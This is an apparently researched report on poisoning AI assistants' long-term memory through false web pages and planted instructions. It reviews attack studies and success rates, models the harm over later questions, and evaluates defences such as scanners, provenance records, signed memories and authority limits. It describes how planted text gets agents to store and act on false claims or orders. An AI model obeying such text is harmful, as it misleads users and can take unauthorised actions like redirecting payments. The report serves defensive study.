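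On a website that worked normally, the most successful attack on GPT-5.2 made it carry out the unwanted action in 22% of tasks. The figure was 20% for GPT-OSS-120B and below 6% for the other four models. The highest rate in the study, 32.5% for GPT-5-mini, occurred when the researchers made the website malfunction by dropping 40% of the clicks, reversing every scroll and scrambling whatever the agent typed. Without these faults, the same attack succeeded in 3.6% of tasks.

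Zou and colleagues conclude that agents become easier to manipulate when they are struggling, but two features of the test probably account for part of the increase. This version of the attack was written to take effect when the agent ran into difficulty, which rarely happened on a working site. The agents also had up to 37 steps on the faulty site, compared with 15 on the working one, and one harmful action at any step counted as a successful attack. The agents were not very capable at their ordinary work, and GPT-5.2 completed only 17% of the tasks without any attack.

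In MINJA, a 2025 attack by Dong and colleagues, the attacker talked to the agent as an ordinary user, without using a web page, and led it to store harmful records. The agent then recalled those records when another user asked a question. The attack requires both users to share a memory store, which Zou and colleagues call unrealistic because users normally have separate ones. That criticism is fair for a consumer assistant, but a company that attaches several agents to one writable store creates the conditions MINJA needs.

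### Plain false claims

Most of these attacks plant an instruction, whereas the Halden page, in its simplest form, only makes a false statement.

| Test | What the attacker supplied | What the memory then held |
|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | An instruction in a document | Mostly false facts or requests attributed to the user, with some claims about companies |
| Dash and colleagues | Instructions, false facts and false records, depending on the case | User preferences, claims about the world and procedures |
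| Huang and colleagues | An instruction in a document | A rule that looks like the user's request |
| Yang and colleagues | An instruction in a tool result | A rule or preference, as rewritten by each memory system |
| Zou and colleagues | An instruction on a web page | A raw browsing record that contains the instruction |
| MINJA | Questions from another user | Harmful records of past tasks |
| Rehberger's demonstration | An instruction in outside content | A standing order to the assistant |

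The MPBench cases most like the Halden page contain a false fact and no instruction. OpenClaw stored 8% of these facts and Hermes stored 65%. Once a fact was in memory, it affected 6% of later sessions with OpenClaw and 42% with Hermes. A planted claim can therefore affect later sessions without an instruction, though a cautious agent may rarely store one.

Even these cases differ from the Halden page. In Dash and colleagues' example, a document falsely describes entering a password on an outside website as standard procedure. This is a claim about the world, but it also describes an action for the agent to take. "Halden lost its certificate" doesn't mention any action, so the model has to infer that it should suggest another brand. It is unclear whether that makes such a claim less effective or just harder to notice.

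The evidence on plain false claims is therefore thin. It comes from one model in two agents, one of which stored such claims at eight times the rate of the other. The experiments in which memory systems stored an assistant's passing errors add some indirect support, but the researchers didn't test whether those errors affected later answers. To find out how an assistant would treat the Halden page, a builder would have to test the assistant on similar pages.

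A builder could test this by putting a false claim about a product on a web page, having the assistant research the product, and checking whether the assistant's memory contains the claim. The builder would then start new conversations and ask about that product, similar products and something unrelated. An assistant that saves nothing from the web would pass this test, so the builder would also run trials with a true claim to see how much useful material the assistant stores.

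### How realistic the tests are

One objection to this research is that its conditions favour the attacker. The memory store may start empty or nearly empty, the researchers may have refined the planted text over many attempts, and they usually choose a later question that matches that text. In January 2026, researchers who tested this kind of attack on agents that query health records reported that it was much less effective when the store already held legitimate records.

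Yang and colleagues found something similar when they first filled each memory with about 50 ordinary conversations. The planted text then affected at most 5% of later tasks in any of the five systems. Letta had been the most vulnerable by this measure. It now recalled the text in 8% of later tasks, down from 56%, and the agent never acted on the text.

Existing memories seem to interfere mainly with recall and do little to prevent storage. Even with the added conversations, four of the five systems stored the planted text in at least 96% of trials. Pulipaka and colleagues ran half of their storage trials with memories already in place, and GPT-5.5 stored planted conversation memories about as often with them as without. Planted text that isn't recalled at first can therefore stay in memory and be recalled later, when the user asks a relevant question.

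Planted text can affect a large share of users even if it influences a small share of tasks, because a single action, such as forwarding an invoice to a stranger, can be enough to cause harm. In Memora, with the conversations added, the planted text influenced only 5% of later tasks but caused at least one harmful action in 45% of the task sequences.

The filler conversations in MemoryDojo had little to do with the agent's tasks. The benchmark didn't test notes on the same subject as the planted text, which would compete with it more directly.

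Some of the simplifications may make the attacks look weaker than they are. Pulipaka and colleagues gave the assistant a single altered document once, and expect that several documents or repeated exposure could increase the success rate. A person choosing a filter might read five reviews in an afternoon, some of them copied from each other. In the MPBench cases, OpenClaw stored 45% of messages that the attacker repeated across its inputs, compared with 18% of those that directly commanded it to remember.

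## Estimating how many answers one poisoned page can affect

An assistant without persistent memory can repeat the false claim about the Halden only if it retrieves a page containing that claim. Once the page's owner takes it down, or other pages push it out of the search results, the page stops affecting answers. With persistent memory, the page can also affect answers through what the assistant stored from it, and a rough calculation can compare the two routes. The calculation depends on how often assistants find planted claims on the web and how often they believe them.

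### Poisoning without memory

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions for a planted text to work. The system must retrieve it for the question, and it must then lead the model to the attacker's answer. In the tests, the attacker chose the questions in advance and added five texts for each, but could not read the database or query the model. On one set of questions, the system gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time, although the database held about 2.7 million ordinary texts. A large database offers little protection because the model sees only the few texts most similar to the question.

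That attack used five texts per question. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), it works only when the search retrieves more planted texts than correct ones. By that reasoning, a single Halden page would fail if the search also returned two pages with the filter's correct status.

A single page can do more damage when it appears first in search results. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four invented webs with 15,476 articles and asked six models 587 questions about them, ten times each. In half of the trials, they placed one false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and GPT-4o's fell from 27.2% to 3.8%. The models could keep searching, but GPT-5 made about as many tool calls per question with the false article (6.6) as without it (6.5). A small group of people using the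 same search tool answered 93% of the questions correctly with the false article and 98% without it.

Shah and Ozgur fixed the article's rank themselves, so their results show how often models accept what a top-ranked page says, but not a page's chances of reaching the top. None of the six models is current, and newer ones may check more carefully.

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) describes a test on the live web. The researchers invented ten topics, including a smart-home device and a television show, and published three posts about each. They then asked ten AI search services three questions per topic every day for a week. Of the 2,100 responses, 32.4% cited a planted post and 28.8% repeated a distinctive detail from one. For the smart-home device, the closest match to a water filter, the figures were 22.4% and 16.7%. Only three of the ten services cited any of the posts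 about that device.

These rates are probably higher than an ordinary false page would achieve. The topics didn't exist, so no other page could contradict the posts, and the researchers published on the platforms that had worked best in an earlier experiment. A response can also repeat a detail while expressing doubt about it. But the results show that the chance of retrieval varies greatly between services.

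### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known real case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that look like news sites and publish Russian propaganda in bulk. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). Sadeghi and Blachez work for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. In their audit, ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The audit used 15 false stories, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI.

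Sadeghi and Blachez concluded that the network was deliberately infiltrating the material that chatbots retrieve. The researchers who coined the term "LLM grooming" for this tactic were more cautious about the network's motive. In their Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, they described getting chatbots to repeat propaganda as its "potential intent".

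Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much lower figures in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. In April 2025, they asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times from each of two countries, and collected 416 responses. Of these, 5% supported a false claim. A Pravda site was cited in 34 responses (8%), four of which used it to support the claim.

Alyukov and colleagues explain the Pravda citations by data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover. Broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, never led to a Pravda citation. All 34 citations came from narrower questions, many about details that appeared only in Pravda stories. They argue that if the network had successfully groomed the chatbots, its sites would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

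They also criticize NewsGuard for not releasing its full set of prompts or its coding rules, and for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters. They say it also counted responses that flagged a claim as disinformation together with responses that repeated it. That could account for a good part of the gap between 33% and 5%. However, their own study was small and ran on a single day. Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its responses, but never cited a Pravda site, so counting citations can miss false claims that reach an answer some other way.

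NewsGuard's later figures don't answer this question because they measure different things. NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that chatbots failed to counter Pravda claims 24% of the time in May 2025, but this includes cases where they gave no answer. The rate of more than 28% in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) covers false news claims in general. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), NewsGuard's overall rate doubled in a year, after chatbots gained web access and declined fewer questions. Those changes also made the chatbots more useful and accurate for some questions.

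The most recent test of several chatbots, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), had more encouraging results. In July, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time, and they left a falsehood unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the ordinary results. Google disputed the method and said such questions are rare.

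Individual products can also get worse. Claude had come first in seven NewsGuard audits, but in April Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez found that its free version repeated pro-Kremlin claims in 3 of 20 answers to typical users' questions (*Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, 2026). The sample was only 20 answers, so the true rate could be quite different.

One of those claims was that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally, but the magazine had published no such report. In NPR's test three months later, Meta AI still attributed the claim to *Le Point*. In the sixth paragraph of its answer, it added that it couldn't find official confirmation, a kind of caveat that memory writers often leave out.

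Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that flooding the web and gaps in good sources can both contribute to false answers from AI tools. The evidence for gaps has grown since 2025. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 AI tools on the same ten pro-China falsehoods in two languages. The tools repeated them 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English, a difference they attribute to the sources and systems behind each language. According to NPR, Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has also found that AI tools are wrong more often when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

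For the Halden, the lack of other sources matters more than the mass publication of false pages. Few sites cover the certificate of a little-known water filter, so a question about it resembles the narrow questions that led to Pravda citations. Even without a coordinated campaign, one false page could make up most of what the assistant finds.

### Companies that try to get into memory

Some businesses already target assistants' memory directly. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that its security researchers had searched 60 days of email traffic for links to AI assistants. They found about 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant something favourable about a company in an assistant's memory. The companies were real businesses in fields such as finance, health and law, and one sold security products. Free tools for making such links were available to anyone.

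Most of these prompts sat behind buttons that offered to summarize a page with AI. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with the prompt already filled in, so the assistant received it as the user's own message. Unlike the Halden page, these prompts don't have to be retrieved from the web to affect the assistant. The assistant also has more reason to follow them, because users are allowed to tell it what to remember.

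The 50 prompts are only attempts, and Microsoft didn't count how many people clicked or how many assistants stored anything. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. The report therefore shows that companies see commercial value in being remembered by assistants, but it can't be used to estimate a write rate.

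Many of the prompts asked the assistant to treat a whole website as trustworthy. If stored, such a record could affect answers on every subject the site covers, whereas the Halden note affects only answers about water filters. Microsoft also warns that an assistant might extend that trust to comments and forum posts on the site, which strangers can write.

### A formula for both effects

Suppose a user asks a series of questions about water filters, each in a new conversation. The Halden page is online for the first few questions and then disappears. The calculation uses seven quantities, with values chosen only for illustration.

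| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Related questions the user asks in total | 50 |
| L | Related questions the user asks while the page is online | 10 |
| p | Chance that the assistant retrieves the page for one of these L questions | 0.1 |
| a | Chance that the page, once retrieved, changes that answer | 0.5 |
| w | Chance that the assistant stores the claim after retrieving the page | 0.3 |
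| r | Chance that the software recalls the stored claim for a later related question | 0.9 |
| u | Chance that the recalled claim changes the answer | 0.5 |

For one question, the chance that the assistant retrieves the page and adopts its claim is p × a. Over L questions, the average number of answers that the page changes directly is

direct effect = L × p × a

With the values in the table, this is 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the page changes one answer for every two users in this situation.

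Estimating the effect through memory starts with the chance that the claim is in the store when the user asks question i. For each question asked while the page is online, the assistant has a chance of p × w of retrieving the page and storing the claim, so the chance that the claim is still not stored after k such questions is (1 − pw)^k. Before question i, the user has asked i − 1 questions, at most L of them while the page was online. The chance that the claim is already stored is therefore 1 − (1 − pw)^min(i−1, L), where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers.

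The software then has to recall the claim and the model has to use it, with a chance of r × u. Adding this up over all N questions gives

memory effect = Σ [1 − (1 − pw)^min(i−1, L)] × r × u, for i = 1 to N

In the example, p × w is 0.03 and r × u is 0.45. Memory can't affect the first answer, because the store doesn't yet contain the claim. The chance that it changes the second is 0.03 × 0.45, or about 1.4%. By the eleventh question, the chance that the claim is in the store is 1 − 0.97^10, or 26%, so the chance that memory changes the answer is 11.8%. It stays at 11.8% for the remaining questions, because the note remains in the store after the page is gone. The expected number of changed answers is 0.56 for the first ten questions and 4.73 for the other forty, or about 5.3 in total.

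So memory changes more than ten times as many answers as the page does directly. But if the assistant stores the claim only 1% of the times it retrieves the page, and everything else stays the same, the memory effect falls to about 0.2, less than half the direct effect.

### How far to trust the numbers

Adding the two effects could count some answers twice, because an answer given while the page is online may draw on both the page and the stored note. The overlap can't be larger than the direct effect, so in the first example the total lies between 5.3 and 5.8.

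The formula also treats the L questions as independent, but a search engine that shows the page for one question will probably show it for the next. In the extreme case, a tenth of users get the page on every question while it is online and the rest never do. The direct effect is still 0.5 on average, but the memory effect drops from 5.3 to about 2.1. Nearly all of the harm then falls on that tenth, who each get about 20 changed answers.

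The chances of storing the claim on different occasions might not be independent either, because an assistant that has checked the claim and rejected it may be less likely to store it the next time.

The formula also assumes that the stored claim never changes and that the recall and use rates are constant. It therefore leaves out consolidation, correct memories that keep the false one out, and any effect the note has on what the assistant later searches for or stores.

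The illustrative values for the direct effect are not extreme. They imply that the page changes 5% of answers while it is online, the same share of answers that supported a false claim in the test by Alyukov and colleagues. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* reports a rate of 28.8%, which would raise the direct effect to about 2.9 answers over ten questions, but that rate comes from three posts per topic and no competing sources.

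The values for memory are harder to judge because the measured rates differ so much. If we use the rates Dash and colleagues found for plain false facts and keep the other values unchanged, the memory effect is about 0.2 for OpenClaw and about 9.3 for Hermes.

### The write rate and the number of later questions

When p × w is small, a simpler formula gives nearly the same comparison. The chance that the claim is in the store after k questions is then about k × p × w, and adding up these chances gives

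memory effect / direct effect ≈ (w × r × u / a) × (N − (L + 1) / 2)

The retrieval chance p no longer appears because making a page easier to find increases the damage it does directly and through memory in roughly the same proportion. Whether memory matters more than the page itself depends mainly on how often the assistant stores what it reads, how often it acts on what it has stored, and how many related questions come later.

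At a write rate of 1%, the simpler formula gives a ratio of 0.4, which matches the full calculation. At 30%, it gives 12, a little above the true ratio of 10.6, because storing the same claim twice adds nothing. In the example, the effect through memory equals the page's direct effect at a write rate of about 2.5%. At 1%, the user would have to ask roughly 117 related questions for the two effects to be equal.

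The next table changes one value of the example at a time.

| Change | Direct effect | Memory effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 5.3 |
| The assistant stores the claim 1% of the time | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| The user asks 15 questions in total | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| The page disappears after 5 questions | 0.25 | 3.0 |
| The page disappears after 1 question | 0.05 | 0.7 |

Taking the page down early helps because fewer assistants read it. But even a page that is online for only one question changes 0.7 answers through memory, more than a page online for ten questions changes directly. In the original example, about nine in ten of the answers changed through memory come after the page is gone.

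The direct effect may continue after a page disappears if the claim exists elsewhere. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 but then began to cite the Pravda network's posts on VK, a Russian social network. This would extend the period during which the assistant can still find the claim, so L in the formula would grow.

### Several agents with one store

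A shared store creates more chances to save the claim and lets the claim affect more later questions. Suppose the twelve purchasing agents from the earlier example each handle 50 related questions, including ten while the page is online.

| | Write rate 30% | Write rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect, all twelve agents | 6 | 6 |
| Memory effect, separate stores | 63 | 2.4 |
| Memory effect, one shared store | 250 | 28 |

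With separate stores and a write rate of 30%, each agent has a 26% chance of holding the claim when the page disappears. With a shared store, the agents have had 120 chances to save the claim, and the store has a 97% chance of containing it. Sharing therefore multiplies the memory effect by about four.

At a write rate of 1%, sharing one store among the twelve agents multiplies the effect by almost twelve. Memory then changes more than four times as many answers as the page does directly, whereas with separate stores it adds little to the risk from the page. A developer who measures a 1% write rate on a single agent might therefore underestimate the risk of a shared store.

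### When memory adds little

For many claims, the user asks few later questions. Someone who buys one water filter might ask two questions while the page is online and a third about the cottage afterwards. With the other values from the first example, the direct effect is then 0.1 and the memory effect 0.04. Fifty related questions are more realistic for a purchasing department, or for a subject the user returns to every week, such as an investment or an illness.

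Memory also adds less, relative to the page's direct effect, when the page stays online. If the assistant can retrieve the page for all 50 questions, the direct effect is 2.5 answers, while the memory effect at a write rate of 1% is about 0.5.

The use rate, u, can also be low. It may be close to zero if the assistant searches again for every question about a product and gives current sources more weight than its own notes, even though the claim is still in the store. Questions on unrelated subjects hardly count towards N, since models rarely used planted memories to answer them. If an assistant stores nothing from web research, its write rate is zero, and a false page can affect only the answers for which the assistant retrieves it.

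## Limiting what untrusted pages can write and what recalled memories can do

An assistant that stores nothing from the web has to repeat its research every time. A developer who wants to keep some of that research can filter pages before the model reads them, restrict what enters the memory store, and limit what the assistant does with the memories it recalls. Even an imperfect safeguard helps, because untrusted pages that write to memory less often change fewer answers.

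### Scanning pages for planted text

A scanner checks each page before the assistant reads it, then blocks the page or cuts out suspicious passages. Dash and colleagues used attacks from MPBench and a set of harmless inputs to test whether four existing defences against prompt injection also catch attacks on memory.

Some of the attacks had recognizable signs, such as a command to remember something or a message repeated many times. Others looked like ordinary content, such as a false fact or an invented record of a past success.

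| Defence | All attacks detected | Attacks with recognizable signs detected | Ordinary-looking attacks detected | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |
| PIGuard, retrained on memory attacks | 47.7% | 48.3% | 46.7% | 5.3% |
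| CommandSans, retrained | 61.0% | 72.8% | 43.3% | 8.7% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.6% | 74.5% | 42.3% | 2.7% |

PromptArmor, which uses a language model with 70 billion weights, had the best balance but still missed a third of all attacks and more than half of the ordinary-looking ones. Retraining helped PIGuard with the ordinary-looking attacks, but adapting PromptArmor made it slightly worse.

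The overall rates also depend on the mix of attacks. Judging from the figures, about 60% of the test attacks had recognizable signs. If most false pages on the web just make false statements without such signs, a scanner would catch a smaller share of them.

Scanners make an assistant less useful mainly through false alarms. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 pages contain planted text. At PromptArmor's rates, a scanner would catch 68 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 clean pages. An assistant could probably do without those clean pages, but CommandSans in its original form would flag nearly half of all pages.

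Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, gives a theoretical reason not to rely on such filters. For any fixed filter that judges a memory only by its content, an attacker with unlimited attempts can write a false memory that passes. The proof assumes that fluent text exists close to any question in embedding space, and that adding a false sentence to a long, relevant text barely moves its embedding. This is a worst-case result, and a filter could still stop many real attacks. In Sharma's tests, however, a filter based on keywords, word patterns and unusual meaning did little, and attacks using false company policies still succeeded in 87 to 100% of trials.

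Scanners do better when they look for a specific attack. Pulipaka and colleagues planted instructions in documents and had language models find and remove them. The best model scored above 0.96 out of 1 for locating the instructions. They also trained simple detectors on a model's internal activity while it read a document. After training on only 125 documents, these detectors scored above 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of poisoned and clean documents.

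Only someone with access to the model's internals can use such a detector, and a detector trained on one model scored 0.74 to 0.85 on others even after a mathematical adjustment. These scanners and detectors also searched for an instruction to save a memory, which the plain Halden page does not contain.

### Telling the model what not to store

A developer can also tell the model not to save memories from outside text. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka and colleagues tried four versions of this defence on their six models. The first was a plain instruction in the system prompt, and the second was an instruction that an automated process had refined against evasive attacks. In the third, the software tagged outside text and added a strict reminder not to form memories from anything inside the tags. The fourth combined the tags with the plain instruction.

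The researchers tested each defence against their original attack and against an adapted version developed with access to the defended prompt's format. Each cell in the table shows the share of planted conversation memories that the model stored under the original attack, then under the adapted one. Without a defence, the model stored 64 to 99.8% of them under the original attack.

| Defence | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
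|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 96.8% / 93.2% | 94.6% / 90.4% | 21.0% / 6.6% | 0% / 0% | 86.6% / 98.8% | 89.4% / 96.6% |
| Refined instruction | 0% / 2.6% | 1.2% / 15.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 6.2% / 64.6% | 0.4% / 25.2% |
| Tags and reminder | 69.6% / 84.0% | 4.6% / 4.8% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 4.8% / 3.2% | 78.8% / 67.4% |
| Plain instruction and tags | 16.0% / 26.4% | 1.8% / 2.6% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.2% | 3.4% / 3.0% | 68.2% / 56.4% |

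The refined instruction appeared effective on Kimi until the attack was adapted, which raised the share of the attack's memories that were stored from 6.2% to 64.6%. For memories meant to influence an agent's actions, the share rose from 2.5% to 37.5%. DeepSeek's rate also rose sharply, to 25.2% in the paper's table but 21.8% in its text.

No defence was best for every model. Tags worked well on Kimi and badly on DeepSeek, while the refined instruction worked better on DeepSeek. A developer who switches to another model would have to repeat the test.

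The adapted attack sometimes did worse than the original, as with Claude and the plain instruction. An attacker can use whichever version works, so the higher number in each cell is the better estimate of the remaining risk. A more persistent attacker might succeed more often than either version did.

Pulipaka and colleagues checked that models with the plain or refined instruction still saved memories when users asked them to. For a research assistant, it also matters whether the model still saves true findings from honest pages. A model that obeyed the reminder about tagged text would presumably save neither true findings nor false ones. That would keep the Halden claim out of memory even if nobody recognized it as false, but the trial didn't include plain claims like it.

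The trial also covered only setups in which the model that answers the user writes the memories. If a separate program writes them later from the saved conversation, the tags around the page may be gone. The software would also have to mark the assistant's answer as based on untrusted text, as OpenClaw does until the user's next message.

### Read-only stores, confirmation and quarantine

Software can block a write to memory even when the model ignores an instruction not to make it. The simplest way to do this is to make the memory store read-only, but then the assistant can't save anything it learns, so a person or another program has to update the store. A false claim can still get in if that person copies it from a session's report without checking it.

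A less restrictive method is to ask the user. *PerMIT* (2026) describes a memory system that labels each block of text by how it arrived and never edits it afterwards. Before untrusted text can reach a tool, such as one that sends email, the software must show the user the exact text and the user must accept it for that tool. The software then makes a new, confirmed copy for that use and leaves the original untrusted. The system also treats text the user pastes in as untrusted, unlike text the user types. This would cover a summary imported from another assistant.

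Showing the user the exact text of a note before saving it helps against hidden instructions, because the user would probably notice an order to forward invoices to a stranger. It helps less with the Halden claim, because a user who sees "Save: Halden lost its certificate?" has no reason to refuse. A better question would include the source, such as "Save this claim from one review site, which quotes an unnamed installer?" But if the assistant asks about every note, users will probably start accepting them without reading.

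The software can also save claims from untrusted sources in a part of the store that it doesn't load automatically. Dash and colleagues suggest this approach, which is called quarantine. OpenClaw's daily notes already work much like this. The agent can still retrieve quarantined claims, but it may not search for them.

How well quarantine works depends on the rule for releasing claims. If the software releases any claim it finds on two pages, a second review site that copied the first would be enough to release the Halden note.

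### A source record for the Halden claim

Most of these safeguards depend on information about where a memory came from, so the software has to save that information with the memory. The table shows a possible source record for the Halden, assuming the assistant read the article on July 3, 2026.

| Field | Entry | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The Halden water filter has lost its safety certificate | The memory writer |
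| Who made the claim | An unnamed installer, quoted by a review site | The memory writer |
| Page | The article's address, with a copy of the sentence | The software |
| Page date | June 12, 2026 | The software |
| Date read | July 3, 2026 | The software |
| Origin | Untrusted web page | The software |
| Confirmation | None; nobody has checked the certifying body's register | The software, after a check |
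| Derived notes | None yet | The software |
| Expiry | July 17, 2026 | A rule set by the developer |
| Allowed use | Can prompt a new search; can't rule out the Halden in advice or a purchase | A rule set by the developer |

The full wording of the claim lets a reader understand it without the conversation. The copied sentence lets a person check whether the memory writer changed its meaning, even if the page has disappeared. The two dates keep the software from treating an old article as new just because the assistant read it recently. The list of derived notes starts empty, and the software adds any later note based on the claim, so that someone who has to remove the claim can find the notes that depend on it.

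The software has to record each memory's origin, because a planted instruction could make the model enter "user" if the model filled in that field. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a system that sets a memory's trust level by the channel the text arrived through. User messages and system settings rank higher, while web pages, tool results and text from other agents are untrusted. A program can give a memory a lower trust level than the program's own, but never a higher one.

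When an agent summarizes text, its memory system must also keep a record of where the text came from. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a page and saves a note in its own words, so the note seems to come from the agent. Louck's system labels such a note as untrusted because its source was untrusted. It keeps the labels in a separate log that the memory writer can't edit. In a test with Mem0, the labels survived when the stored text was rewritten by Mem0.

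Such a label records where a text came from, so software can assign it without knowing whether the text is true. *Utility Under Attack* points out that an untrusted memory may be accurate and a trusted one wrong.

The record therefore has separate fields for the page and for confirmation. Wang and colleagues' survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* calls a link from evidence to a claim a "candidate" when the evidence may have contributed to the claim but nobody has established that the evidence supports it. The link between the review site and the Halden claim would be a candidate. Checking the register could change it to support or contradiction.

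The expiry date is based on a judgement about how quickly a claim might become outdated and how easy it is to check. Two weeks is short, but a certificate is easy to look up. An expired claim can stay in the store as a reason to search again. A date alone can't correct the error, because the new search might find the same article.

A full record takes up far more space than "Halden lost its certificate", and the extra space adds up in products that load every memory into each conversation. The software could store the full record and give the model only a short version with the origin, date and confirmation.

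### Filtering memories by signature

The software can filter recalled memories before the model receives them. Sharma does this with digital signatures. A trusted program signs each memory with a secret key as the agent saves it, and the software later ignores any memory without a valid signature. In tests with invented company policies, this reduced the attack success rate from 93–100% to zero when the attacker wrote directly to the database.

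Signing memories doesn't help when the agent saves the false memory itself, because the software signs that memory like any other. The Halden note would have a valid signature. A signature shows only that the memory came through the normal process and that nobody has altered it since.

### Outvoting a false memory

To guard against false memories with valid signatures, Sharma adds a second step that limits the influence of any one memory. The software finds the 20 memories most similar to the question, then picks five of them at random and has the model answer using those five. It repeats the random pick and the answer for a total of five rounds. Another model then judges each answer, and the software returns one that matches the most common verdict.

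If one of the 20 memories is false, each random group of five has a one in four chance of including it. The false memory can win a majority only if it is in at least three of the five groups. The chance of that is

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104

The three terms are the chances that the false memory is in exactly three, four and all five groups. There are ten ways to choose three groups out of five and five ways to choose four. The terms add up to 10.4%, which is an upper limit because the calculation assumes that the false memory corrupts every answer it can reach. In 450 trials with a false policy already in the store, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time. In another test, an attacker got the agent to save the false policy during a conversation, and the method reduced the attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%.

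This limit, which Sharma calls a certificate, depends on how many of the recalled memories are false.

| False memories | Memories to choose from | Upper limit on successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10.4% |
| 2 | 20 | 40.2% |
| 3 | 20 | 68.4% |
| 1 | 11 | 41.5% |

If the assistant saved the Halden claim after three separate conversations, the method would offer little protection. The method also needs many memories to choose from, although they don't all have to be about water filters.

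The proof assumes that the judge sorts the answers correctly. Each test question had a known right answer and a known false one. A judge in a real product would have no answer key for the Halden, though it could perhaps group the answers by whether they advise against the Halden.

The method needs ten model calls per question instead of one, and it reduced correct answers to ordinary questions from 90% to 85%. The loss could be larger for a fact that appears in only one memory. With 20 memories, a true note would also be in only about a quarter of the groups, so the other groups would usually outvote it too. The 85% appears to come from a store with ten ordinary memories, where each would have been in about half the groups.

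Sharma also tested a simpler method, which compares the answer based on memory with an answer the model gives without it. If the two disagree, the software uses the one given without memory. This method let through only 3.8% of attacks, but it has no proven limit. It would presumably also reject true memories about anything the model didn't already know, which are the ones a user needs most.

### Showing the source and the status

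If the software passes a doubtful memory to the model, it should include the memory's source and status. Without that information, telling the model to be careful does little. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave nine models an outdated company policy and its replacement without showing which was current. The models took the unsafe action allowed by the old policy in 43.1% of trials. Adding an instruction to disregard outdated facts reduced this only to 37.2%. When the software used the memory store's status marks to withhold the outdated policy, the models took the unsafe action in none of the 1,620 trials.

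The outdated policy was a genuine company record, so it would have passed a source check. A filter therefore has to check whether a memory is still valid as well as where it came from. That is why the Halden record includes an expiry date and a confirmation field.

The software can show the same information to the user. The assistant could write, "In July, I found one review site that reported the Halden had lost its certificate. I haven't confirmed this," rather than only recommending another brand. The user could then check the register or mention that the filter came with a valid certificate. This adds a sentence or two to the answer. Louck recommends showing the source whenever an answer draws on untrusted memory, but didn't test whether users take it into account.

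### Limiting what a memory can authorize

An agent that can send money or change settings needs a stricter limit, because a user may see an explanation too late to stop the action. Louck's system sets a memory's authority when saving it. A memory from the user or a trusted tool can authorize an action, a note the agent wrote on its own can inform an answer, and a memory from a web page can't authorize any action.

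If an action depends on an untrusted memory, the software allows it only when at least two independent trusted sources confirm the relevant detail, such as the account that will receive a payment. Otherwise, it asks the user to approve that exact action. The approval works only once, so an attacker can't reuse it for a different payment.

Louck compared this design with other kinds of defence on eight models from six companies. In the direct attack, the memory's untrusted origin was still visible. In the disguised attacks, it was hidden because the agent had rewritten the text, a trusted tool had repeated it, or several planted texts appeared to agree.

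| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Unconfirmed legitimate actions carried out without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Score for how trustworthy the content looks | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Links showing which record came from which | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Tracking of untrusted data within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Authority fixed by source | 0% | 0% | 0% |

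All five versions carried out every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. The drawback, shown in the last column, is that the agent has to ask the user about legitimate actions that lack this confirmation. When Louck removed the rule that lets trusted sources confirm a memory, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%.

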